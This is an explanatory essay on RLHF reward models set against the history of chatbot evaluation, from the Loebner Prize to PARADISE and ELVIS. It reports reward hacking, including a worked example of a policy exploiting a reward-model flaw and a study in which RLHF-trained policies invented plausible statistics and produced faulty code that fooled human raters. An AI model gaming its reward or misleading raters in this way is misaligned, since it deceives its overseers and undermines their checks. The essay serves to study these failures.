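# What decades of chatbot evaluation teach about reward models

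## What is a reward model, and what does it share with a chatbot score?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which outputs people prefer. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, and developers use that number to train another model, most often the language model behind a chatbot. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI credited RLHF when it announced ChatGPT in 2022, and it is still a standard stage in training language models.

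Attempts to score chatbots are much older than reward models. ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, appeared in 1966. Over the following decades, researchers ran contests with human judges, counted the words a reply shared with a human-written one, computed perplexity (how badly a model predicts the next word of real text), timed how long users kept talking, handed out questionnaires, and eventually fitted models to people's ratings. These scores failed in various ways, many of them well documented. A reward model also produces a score, but developers then train a system to raise it. Reward models may share some of the old failures, though others may have been specific to the earlier methods.

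### Conversation without an answer key

Some dialogue systems are built to complete a task. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, give the example of a ticket reservation system, which has to find out the origin, the destination, and the date and time of departure. An evaluator can check whether the traveller ended up with the right train, and can also count the turns, since the ideal dialogue of this kind meets the user's goal in as few exchanges as possible.

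In open conversation, the user just wants to chat, so there is no booking to inspect at the end. The turn count also has a different meaning, because builders of these systems usually want long dialogues. Deriu and colleagues write that without a goal or a fixed structure, it is unclear which attributes of a conversation bear on its quality. Most evaluators have settled for asking whether the replies are appropriate or whether they seem human, and both questions are coarse.

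Anyone who scores a chatbot against a single recorded reply will fail many good answers, because the same message can have several good replies with almost no words in common. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem. In an example from *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019), a caller reports a break-in and the dispatcher in the recorded dialogue asks when it happened. The dispatcher could just as well have asked whether anyone was hurt or whether the intruder was still in the house, or promised to send someone right away. Gupta and colleagues also had crowd workers write four further replies to each point in a thousand everyday dialogues. Other workers rated 92% of a sample of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals.

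Today's assistants face the same problem whenever a request has no single right answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. A reader has to judge, because the answer can't be looked up like the name of a president. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the result, so developers now reward correct answers directly and rely less on reward models.

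### From judgements to a number

Since no answer key exists, people have to score or compare the replies. These raters are slow and expensive, though, and a second panel may not agree with the first. So researchers collect a limited number of human judgements, build something that imitates them, and use its score wherever they would have liked to ask a person, whether to compare two finished systems or to train a new one. Tools that otherwise look quite different share this process.

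| Score | What people supply | What produces the number | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | A reference reply, written by a person | A formula that counts shared words | Comparing systems |
| Trained metric | Ratings of replies, for instance from 1 to 5 | A model that predicts the ratings | Comparing systems |
| Reward model | Choices between two replies | A model that predicts the choices | Training a system |

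Something can be lost at every link. Raters in a controlled setting may not want what users want, and Lambert treats the assumption that the two match as the basic proxy in RLHF. A model that imitates the raters' judgments may rely on a feature that merely tends to accompany good replies. A score that is good enough for one purpose may also be a poor guide for another, and this is where reward models differ from the other entries in the table.

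### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry formula

To gather data for a reward model, developers show a rater a prompt with two replies and ask which is better. The record of one such choice is a preference pair. Turning a pile of pairs into a score for single replies takes a statistical model, and the usual one comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. It applies equally well to chess players or football teams. Give every reply a reward r; the probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

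P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.2. The gap is 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. If the rater chose A, the training loss is the negative natural logarithm, −ln(0.73), or 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is −ln(0.27), or 1.31. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all the pairs, which widens the gap where the model already gives the rater's choice the higher reward and narrows or reverses it where it does not. Widening the gap lowers the loss by less and less as the gap grows, since a gap of 3 already gives a probability of 0.95 and a loss of only 0.05.

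In practice, the reward model is a language model. Its developers add a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the reply into one number, then train the model on the pairs. They often make only one pass through the data so that the model doesn't memorise the pairs.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would yield the same 0.73, so a reward has no natural zero, and a score of 1.2 does not show whether the reply is good, whereas a rating of four out of five is meant to. The pair also omits the rater's reasons. If A was both more accurate and more politely worded, the model can lower its loss by rewarding either accuracy or politeness, and this pair provides no basis for choosing between them. Lambert regards the formula as a useful approximation that reduces preferences with many dimensions to one, and notes that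 it treats judgements as independent although a rater's preferences may shift over a long run of labelling.

### Putting the number to work

The model in training, the one that writes the replies, is called the policy. RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. The policy writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Formally, it seeks the policy π that maximises

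E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's reply, E is the average over many prompts and replies, and π_ref is a fixed copy of the starting model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over replies that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are the same, and it grows large when the policy often produces replies that the starting model would almost never have produced. The KL penalty is this divergence times β, a constant the developers choose.

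A simple example shows how much depends on β. Suppose A and B, with their rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, are the only possible replies, and the starting model writes each half the time. Without a penalty, the best policy always writes A. With a penalty, the log odds of A under the best policy equal the gap in reward divided by β. At β = 1, the policy writes A 73% of the time, exactly the share of raters who would choose it. At β = 0.1, the penalty is lighter and the policy writes A 99.995% of the time, even though still only 73% of raters would choose it.

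According to Lambert, researchers applied such a penalty to dialogue agents well before large language models were popular, and most RLHF implementations still used one in 2026. But divergence is only a rough measure of how much a policy has changed. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that a very small but well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour, and that divergence is unsuitable for comparing methods because they use it so differently.

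A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. Best-of-n sampling means drawing n replies to the same prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of WebGPT, a model that answered questions with the help of a web browser. Its best-of-64 version outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps in part because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts. Even best-of-4 significantly raised human preference for the answers. But best-of-64 requires the system to write 64 replies for each one that the user sees.

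### Goodhart's law

The title of that post refers to Charles Goodhart, a British economist. In 1975 he wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a reward model has one flaw, which is that it adds a full point to any reply containing a certain stock phrase, and that one reply in a thousand contains it. An evaluator comparing two chatbots with this model will hardly notice, because the flaw adds about a thousandth of a point to each average and leaves the ranking unchanged. The flaw matters more when the score is used to select replies. If the replies are otherwise equally good, one with the phrase appears and wins for about 6% of prompts under best-of-64, and for 63%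 under best-of-1,000. Reinforcement learning makes the phrase itself more likely. With β at 0.1, the formula from the toy case multiplies the odds of the phrase by about 22,000, and the best policy uses it in 96% of its replies. The reward model has the same flaw throughout, but the replies that reach it are no longer a fair sample of what the starting model would have written.

People who work on RLHF call it reward hacking when a policy earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw like this one. Over-optimisation, a broader term, means raising a score so far that the quality it was meant to measure stops improving or falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may earn high rewards on new prompts as well, but the reward doesn't quite measure what its developers wanted.

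The difference between a measure and a target is one of degree, however. A research group that tries twenty chatbot designs and publishes the one that scores highest has carried out best-of-20 by hand, and a public leaderboard encourages a whole field to do the same. Older chatbot scores were under some optimization pressure too, but RLHF applies far more, automatically and within a single training run.

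### One kind of tool, two literatures

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of tool, because both judge the quality of generated text, both are useful only if they agree with people, and both can rely on spurious cues. Researchers in translation and summarisation were training systems against evaluation metrics years before RLHF was applied to language models. BLEURT, released in 2020 as a metric for generated text, was being tested as a reward a year later. Yet the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established the standard RLHF recipe, cites none of that earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation.

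To find out whether this was typical, Gehrmann examined the citations in up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, roughly 10,000 citations per field per year. A citation counted as belonging to a field if the cited paper's title or abstract contained a signal word, such as "metric" for evaluation or "reward" and "policy" for reward models. Fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to another, while nearly 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other reward-model papers.

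The exact percentages deserve little weight, as Gehrmann also cautions. The count misses papers that call their metric a "method" or a "score", while the term "policy" brings in many papers on general reinforcement learning. Papers on metrics cite other papers on metrics only 15 to 20% of the time, so for them a crossing rate below 10% is less striking than it sounds. The analysis also covers metrics for all generated text, not just chatbot scores. But the pattern held from year to year and with smaller samples, and a separate count is consistent with it. In reward-model papers, 62% of citations went to work less than two years old, compared with 47% in papers on metrics. Research on chatbot evaluation from the 2010s is much older than that.

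Metrics and reward models also differ in scope. A metric tends to measure one defined aspect of quality, while a reward model has to cover whatever users may ask for, including when to refuse, and so builds in the policies of the company that trains it. Gehrmann supports closer contact between the fields with two small experiments that try each field's tools on the other's benchmarks, and recommends that they share what they know about collecting judgements, handling ties and checking whether the size of a score means anything. Gehrmann advises against merging the fields, because Goodhart's law applies to whichever score becomes the target, and a merger could leave a handful of benchmarks steering all development. A developer who uses the same score for training and evaluation has no independent way to tell a better policy from one that has learned to exploit the score's flaws.

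## What did the Loebner contests reward?

Chatbot builders were trying to raise a score decades before anyone trained a policy against a reward model. The score came from the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. If judges can't tell, Turing argued, they have no grounds for calling the person intelligent and the machine not. From 1991, an annual contest called the Loebner Prize ran versions of this test, and its entrants wrote their programs with the judges in mind.

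### The 1991 contest

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, established the prize, and the first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) gives a referee's account of the event. The prize committee knew that no program of the time could pass Turing's test, so it made the task easier. Judges had to keep to a single topic at each terminal and talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile".

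The ten judges had answered a newspaper advertisement and had no special expertise in computer science. Each talked to eight terminals, six connected to programs and two to people, whom the organisers called confederates. The organisers had planned for four confederates and about fifteen minutes per conversation, but they cut these to two confederates and about seven minutes because the rented computers failed and the press had deadlines. Each judge then ranked the terminals from least to most human, and the average rank decided the prize. The judges also drew a line across their rankings to separate the terminals they thought were machines from those they thought were people.

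Both confederates finished ahead of all six programs. The $1,500 prize went to Joseph Weintraub, whose program had the topic "whimsical conversation" and which five of the ten judges placed on the human side of the line. Over the whole contest, judges took a program for a person in 8 of 60 cases. They also took a person for a program in 3 of 20, which is about the same rate. All three of those errors concerned Cynthia Clay, the confederate who talked about Shakespeare, and at least one judge reasoned that no human would know so much about him. (Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, counted only two judges who made this mistake.)

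Some of the errors came from the format. The judges knew that at least two terminals were operated by people, and after the breakdown exactly two were. A judge who followed the instructions and called a person a machine therefore also had to call a machine a person.

### PARRY's finesse

Weintraub's technique was about 25 years old. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s, looks for keywords in the user's message and fills in a template, often repeating the user's own words with the pronouns swapped. Weintraub's program did this too, sometimes badly. When one judge said he was ready for fun and asked for a joke to lift the clouds, the program gave a stock line about the weather and then asked why he needed to tell it that he was ready for fun.

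This reply would have been a failure if the topic had been wine or second-grade schoolwork. But Shieber points out that whimsical conversation is a style, not a topic. A program that is supposed to be whimsical can hardly give a wrong answer. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and waiting for the program to repeat it, or asking the same question several times, but the rule against trickery forbade both.

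Shieber called the strategy "PARRY's finesse", after a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. Colby gave psychiatrists transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients, and they did no better than chance at identifying the program. Paranoid patients are often unresponsive and change the subject, so PARRY's failures looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum answered with a parody, a "model" of infantile autism that never responded and could run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

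Weizenbaum had used a milder version himself. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes a later interview in which he explained that a psychiatrist can ask to hear about San Francisco's fishing fleet without anyone wondering why such a clever man knows nothing about it. He had already advised telling users to talk to the program as they would to a psychiatrist in his 1966 paper on ELIZA, in a passage reproduced in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*. In each case the persona lowers the standard a reply has to meet, so the judge rates the program higher even though it has become no better at conversation.

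### Bigger springs

Shieber concluded that a contest judged on behaviour will either be beyond every entrant or be easy enough for tricks to win. He imagined an annual prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492. An entrant with springs on his shoes wins the first year. Nobody can invent the wing in the twelve months before the next contest, so everyone builds bigger springs, and after twenty-five years the head of the committee announces that the field has made little progress. Useful research would have continued throughout, but it would not have helped anyone jump higher. In the 1992 Loebner contest, with only three programs entered, Weintraub won again with the same strategy, this time under the topic "men vs. women".

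Loebner replied that an annual prize gave people time for long-term ideas, because they could count on another contest the next year. He argued that weak early winners would tempt others to enter. He even defended the springs, suggesting that a serious effort to fly with them might have led people to study stress and strain sooner. He also wanted to develop the Turing test itself, which philosophers had discussed for decades without anyone running it.

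The experience of Michael Mauldin, who entered the first three contests, gives this reply some support. He spent four years on his chatbot, Julia, and the work depended heavily on constant conversation with people in text-based online worlds. Julia matched simple patterns, but Mauldin had grouped the things people commonly said to it so well that the patterns were enough for almost every exchange. The work showed how predictable small talk is, but it is less clear that it brought anyone closer to a machine that understands what people say, which was the progress Shieber cared about.

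### Winning in a month

In 1995 the organisers dropped the topic limits and let judges ask trick questions. Hutchens (1997) reports in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* that all the judges that year worked in the computer industry, most of them as journalists, and that the programs did considerably worse than before. Weintraub still won, beating the 1994 winner, Thomas Whalen, who had given his program a coherent character, an office cleaner suspected of stealing a radio. Whalen concluded that judges would not accept "I don't know" and were more comfortable with a non sequitur.

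Better questioning exposed the programs as machines, but the old tricks still gave entries an advantage because the prize went to the highest-ranked one, however poor it was. A preference pair likewise has a winner even when both replies are bad.

Jason Hutchens set out to show what was wrong with the contest by beating it. He gave himself one month, February 1996, and began by reading the transcripts of every earlier contest. He found that programs gave themselves away most by repeating themselves word for word, and that long replies seemed more human than curt ones. His program, HeX, first looked for a prewritten reply that it had not yet used. If it found none, it checked for the usual traps, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered those with a joke. It then tried a generator of random text, which Hutchens had trained partly on old contest transcripts. After that, it tried hundreds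 of templates for turning the judge's sentence into a non sequitur, and if those failed too, it accused the judge of bad grammar.

Hutchens wrote his account before winning the 1996 contest, according to the University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize*. Later winners put in far more work along similar lines. Wilcox and Wilcox, who won twice in three years, advise in *Making It Real* that a chatbot should tell its life story, keep a consistent personality and respond emotionally, all of which takes a lot of script. The University of Miami dates the contest's end to 2019.

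### The imitation test with language models

Language models have since passed a much stricter version of the test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each interrogator chat with a person and a machine at once, on a split screen, for five minutes. The 284 participants, who were psychology undergraduates and paid online workers, played 1,023 games. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%, and ELIZA, which the researchers included as a check, in 23%.

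Those figures for the two language models depend on a prompt that gave them the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who has limited knowledge of the world, usually answers in fewer than five words, uses some slang and never ends a sentence with a full stop. When instructed only to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and Llama won 38%.

This persona looks much like PARRY's finesse, because nobody expects a bored teenager to be informative. Jones and Bergen accept that style helped, but argue that tricks can't fully explain the result, since the model had to seem more human than an actual person in every game it won. That comparison and ELIZA's poor showing rule out the idea that interrogators would accept anything. Surface features may still have settled many of the choices, and linguistic style was the reason interrogators gave most often.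 But the model also had to keep up its persona whatever the interrogator asked, which no program from the 1990s could do.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the model to ignore its instructions, which the 1991 rules had more or less prohibited, but few of them tried either. A witness's ignorance had also become one of the more reliable signs of a human. The judge who mistook Cynthia Clay for a computer in 1991 because she knew so much about Shakespeare would have been right more often with that reasoning in 2025.

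### From contest judges to raters

The raters who supply preference data for reward models are in a similar position to these judges. They often have a few minutes and no easy way to check what they read, although much depends on how developers ask them to judge. If they reward what looks right, RLHF might produce replies that look right more often than they are right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on tasks with known answers. In the first task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, the policy wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.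 They could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether a reply came from the policy before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. They had too little data to fit a reward model for programming, so they rewarded the programming policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The rule's verdicts matched the raters' judgements almost as well as the raters' judgements matched each other.

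| Source of the reward | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, raters approved the policy's work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though its correctness barely changed. In the first row, they did worse than chance. Raters who checked programs spent slightly longer on those written after training, so laziness doesn't explain the result. The trained policies invented plausible statistics and no longer contradicted themselves halfway through an argument. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test a rater thought to write. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness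 instead, correctness improved and the policy misled raters far less often.

### The missing story

The reading results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. Because the policy couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, there was little to reward except a persuasive argument.

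Chandna and colleagues then reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer language model that could read them, and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The passages therefore account for most of the gain in accuracy, while the choice of model or prompt may have contributed to the original reward hacking.

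Wen's team replied that the limits were part of the design, because training software often truncates long texts and real raters have no time to check a long source. But the published paper mentions neither limit and presents its set-up as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues had the computing budget to retrain only one of the three policies, and they did not repeat the study with human raters. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and restricted the length of the solutions. This may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. The programming result is thus the stronger of the two, though it is based on ten raters and a reward that did not come from a reward model.

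*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some further support. After RLHF, more than 80% of replies earned the top satisfaction rating, and on a marketplace benchmark the replies also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). But these counts of misleading language don't show that anyone reached a wrong conclusion.

The claim that survives is that limited checking by judges or raters is most dangerous on tasks the system can't yet do. This is narrower than the claim in Wen's title and much closer to Shieber's. Like the programs of 1991, the policy in the disputed experiment had no honest way to earn a high score, and it learned tricks instead. Once it had the passage, answering correctly became the easier way to earn reward.

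The parallel is weaker in how the tricks arise. Weintraub and Hutchens wrote theirs by hand, knowing whom they hoped to fool. A policy has no such plan. It tries out replies and drifts towards whatever scores well with a model of the raters, not the raters themselves. Wen and colleagues observe that this makes people harder to exploit than the reward model, because a trick that fools people must also score well with the reward model, while one that fools only the reward model may look absurd to a person. But this search can test far more variations than a contestant with one contest a year, and no author can explain the resulting trick. Before any RLHF, the starting model for the reading task already answered "B" 88.5% of the time, and Wen's team didn't know until Chandna and colleagues told them.

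## How was predicted user satisfaction first used to train dialogue systems?

In the late 1990s, researchers at AT&T surveyed users of ELVIS, a system that read email to people over the phone. They fitted a formula that predicted users' satisfaction and trained ELVIS to increase the predicted satisfaction, making the formula an early example of a learned reward. They used a method that Walker, Litman and colleagues had introduced in *PARADISE* (PARAdigm for DIalogue System Evaluation) in 1997.

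### Two agents and one train

In one example, a caller wants an evening train from Torino to Milano, and the speech recogniser mishears Torino. Agent A asks the caller to confirm each item with a yes or a no. Agent B includes what it understood in its next question and relies on the caller to correct any mistake. Both agents find the right train, at 8 p.m., but the sample dialogue takes 23 utterances with A and 10 with B. The example comes from a 1995 study by Danieli and Gerbino, who found that Agent A succeeded more often but took about twice as long, and had no way to tell whether success or speed mattered more.

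To answer that, Walker and colleagues first put a number on success. They wrote the task down as a list of facts that had to change hands (departure city, arrival city, part of the day, departure time) and compared the facts at the end of each dialogue with an answer key. The measure is kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)),

where P(A) is the share of facts that match the key and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. The paper uses invented data throughout. Over 100 imaginary dialogues each, 79.5% of the facts match for agent A and 59% for agent B, against 7.9% by chance. This gives kappas of 0.777 and 0.555, so A is clearly better at the task.

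Next come the costs, meaning anything a designer would want less of, such as seconds, utterances, or "repair" utterances spent on correcting a misunderstanding. Since these have different units, each measure x becomes N(x), its distance from the average in standard deviations. With an average of 38.6 utterances and a standard deviation of 18.9, a dialogue of 23 utterances scores −0.83. The overall score is then

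Performance = α · N(κ) − w₁ · N(c₁) − w₂ · N(c₂) − …,

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs.

After each dialogue, the user fills in a satisfaction survey, and a linear regression finds the weights α and w that best predict the survey score from success and costs. The paper illustrates this with sixteen imaginary users, eight for each agent. On average, agent A's users have a higher kappa than agent B's (0.83 against 0.66) but also more repair utterances (27 against 10). The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. It drops the total number of utterances, which correlates so closely with repairs that it adds little. With these weights, agent A scores −0.44 and agent B scores 0.44.

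So B scores higher, although it gets more of the facts wrong. Agent A would have scored higher on the same dialogues if success had been weighted nearly three times as heavily as repairs. Even in the invented data, the difference between the agents does not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .07).

Once researchers have the weights, they can score new dialogues without surveying users, as they can with a reward model. With PARADISE, however, a designer chooses a few inputs in advance and can see how much each one counts, somewhat like the rubrics that some developers now write for reward models. Walker and colleagues warned against assuming that weights fitted to one system would suit another.

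### Training ELVIS

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2000) turned this evaluation method into a training signal. The dialogue system, ELVIS, read people their email over the phone. Its policy was a table that matched each situation to a kind of prompt, and Walker left three kinds of choice open. ELVIS could lead the caller with specific questions ("system initiative") or wait for the caller to take the lead ("mixed initiative"). It could summarise a mailbox in three ways. When several messages matched a request, it could list them and start reading the first, only list them, or list them and explain what to say next. Because the choices could vary with the stage of the call, these options combined into 1,062,882 possible policies.

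For training, 73 people made three calls each, 219 in all, while ELVIS chose among the options at random. Callers had to find out things like the time and place of a meeting. Afterwards they reported whether they had completed the task and answered questions about the call, for instance whether ELVIS had understood them, whether the pace was right, and whether they would use it regularly. Their answers added up to a satisfaction score between 8 and 40. The regression produced

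Performance = 0.27 Comp + 0.54 MRS − 0.09 BargeIn% + 0.15 Rejection%.

Comp is 1 if the caller reported completing the task and 0 otherwise. MRS, the mean recognition score, measures how well ELVIS understood the caller. BargeIn% is the rate at which the caller interrupted, and Rejection% is the rate at which ELVIS replied that it had not understood. Walker normalised the inputs, so the weights are comparable, and being understood counted twice as much as completing the task. The formula explained 39% of the variance in satisfaction on the dialogues used to fit it and 38% on held-out dialogues, so it had not overfitted, but it left most of the variance unexplained.

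Walker then gave each training call its predicted performance as a reward, paid at the end, and applied Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. The value of choosing prompt a in situation S is

Q(S, a) = Σ P(S′ | S, a) · max Q(S′, a′),

where the sum runs over the situations S′ that may follow, P is how often each one followed in the training calls, and the maximum is over the prompts a′ available there. Starting from the rewards at the end of the calls, the algorithm works backwards until the values settle, and the policy takes the prompt with the highest value in each situation. A score for a whole conversation can't show which turn pleased the user, an objection that *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) still raises against methods of this kind. ELVIS got around it by trying each option at random in many calls, which was feasible because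 there were so few options.

Under the learned policy, the system led the caller and immediately started reading the first matching message. Six new users tried it on the same tasks, making 18 calls in total.

| Average per call | Training, all calls | Training, system initiative only | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 27.5 | 28.9 | 31.7 |
| Callers reporting the task complete | 85% | 87% | 94% |
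| Mean recognition score | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Interruptions by the caller | 3.7 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Caller's turns | 20.0 | 21.5 | 25.8 |
| Length in seconds | 312 | 339 | 369 |

Satisfaction rose by 4.2 points (p = .047). Walker measured it with new surveys, so the gain reflects callers' own ratings and not just a higher score from a formula. But about a third of the gain comes from dropping mixed initiative, which callers had rated much lower (25.0), and an ordinary comparison of the two styles would have shown that. Six people making three calls each also provide far less evidence than 18 independent callers would. Walker calls the experiment a feasibility test and concedes that conventional methods might have been enough for a problem this small.

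### Odd weights

"Comp" records whether callers believed they had completed the task. In PARADISE, success meant that the facts matched an answer key. ELVIS's callers also wrote down what they had learned, so Walker could have checked their answers, but used perceived completion because earlier results had shown that it predicted satisfaction better. That choice is sensible for predicting satisfaction, but as a reward it gives full credit for a call in which someone confidently writes down the wrong phone number. The published results include only perceived completion, so the rise from 85% to 94% doesn't show whether more callers got the right information.

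The positive weight on rejections is stranger, since most callers dislike hearing that the system has not understood them. In the training calls, mixed initiative had twice the rejection rate of system initiative and lower satisfaction. But the regression estimates the effect of rejections among calls with the same recognition score, and in those calls it may well be better to reject an utterance than to act on a wrong guess. The weight may also be an artifact of fitting overlapping measures, because rejections also affect the recognition score. Either way, a policy free to reject any utterance could have earned reward by saying it had not understood. ELVIS could not do this, because a fixed confidence threshold triggered its rejections and Walker had not opened that choice to learning. Its few options kept it from exploiting the reward's flaws, but a language model that can write any reply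 is not limited in this way.

Callers also took 29% more turns and spent 18% more time on the phone than the training average. PARADISE treats both as costs, but neither had predicted satisfaction well enough to enter the formula, so the formula did not penalize the policy for them. The callers were still more satisfied, which suggests that leaving them out was right, at least for short trials by new users. Someone who checks email this way every morning might feel differently, and Walker expected preferences to change with experience.

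Interruptions are the clearest sign that the formula did not describe the new policy well. They more than doubled, which according to the formula should have lowered satisfaction. The likely reason is that ELVIS now started reading messages without being asked, and callers often interrupted to skip to a different one. In the training calls, interruptions may instead have been a sign of trouble. The formula's weight on interruptions reflected their correlation with satisfaction when ELVIS chose at random, before training changed its choices.

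### Rewarding the right answer

The PARADISE formula was meant to combine task completion with user satisfaction, because Walker thought neither was an adequate reward alone. Callers could complete the tasks with any of ELVIS's strategies, so a reward for completion would have been nearly the same for all of them, and the algorithm would have found no difference between them. Walker also thought that a system that doesn't help people finish their task has failed, however much they like it.

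The same AT&T group tried the alternative on NJFun, a harder system that suggested things to do in New Jersey (Litman, Kearns and colleagues, *Automatic Optimization of Dialogue Management*, 2000). A caller might be assigned to find a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. NJFun received a reward of 1 if it searched its database for exactly that activity, place and time, and 0 otherwise. It had to learn when to ask open questions and when to confirm what the caller had said. There were two options in each of 42 situations, which made about 4.4 trillion possible policies.

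After 311 training dialogues, the system had learned to open with "How may I help you?", ask more restrictive questions if that failed, and confirm mainly what it had recognized with low confidence. In 124 test dialogues with new users, exact completion rose from 52% to 64% (p = .06). A measure that gave partial credit also improved (p = .02). Satisfaction barely changed, from 13.38 out of 20 in training to 13.29 in the test. Litman and colleagues had no explanation for this and left it to future work.

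*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2000), a longer account of NJFun, mentions that some users enjoy frequent confirmation even when it is unnecessary, because it reassures them that the system understands. A policy that learns to skip needless checks may therefore become more accurate where it matters but feel less attentive. This might help explain the satisfaction results, but nobody tested it on NJFun. ELVIS and NJFun also differed in their tasks, users and options, so we can't attribute the contrast in satisfaction to the reward alone. But NJFun does show that a system can get noticeably better at its job without its users reporting that they are happier.

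### Asking only when in doubt

Computing NJFun's reward required an experimenter who knew what the caller wanted. Real callers bring their own goals, and they tend to hang up rather than answer questions. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) therefore trained a reward model and a policy together, on live calls to a restaurant guide for Cambridge. A call earned 20 points if it succeeded and lost one point per turn, so an eight-turn call scored 12 if it succeeded and −8 if it failed. The reward model predicted whether the call had succeeded.

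A neural network first condensed each call into 64 numbers. The reward model then used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates its own uncertainty, to calculate the probability that the caller would report success. If that probability was between 15% and 85%, the system asked the caller, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" and learned from the answer. Otherwise it used its own prediction. To allow for careless answers, the model treated every answer as noisy evidence. The system asked almost every caller at the start, but only about one in six overall (454 times in three runs of 850 calls each).

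Policies trained this way did slightly better than policies trained on every caller's answer. Between the 500th and 850th calls, 90.9% of callers reported success, compared with 87.1%, a statistically significant difference. Su and colleagues attribute the improvement to the allowance for noise. The test asked callers the same question used in training, so it shows only that more people thought they had what they needed.

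Callers' verdicts often disagreed with an objective check of whether the task was completed. One of the comparison policies learned only from calls in which the two agreed, and it took about 700 calls to collect 500 of these. Callers often reported success when the check recorded a failure, and some of them were right. In the paper's example, a caller told to get a restaurant's phone number and address forgets to ask for the address, receives everything he does request, thanks the system and hangs up. Objective completion is therefore an imperfect standard too, because it measures success against a goal that the experimenter wrote and the caller may not have kept in mind.

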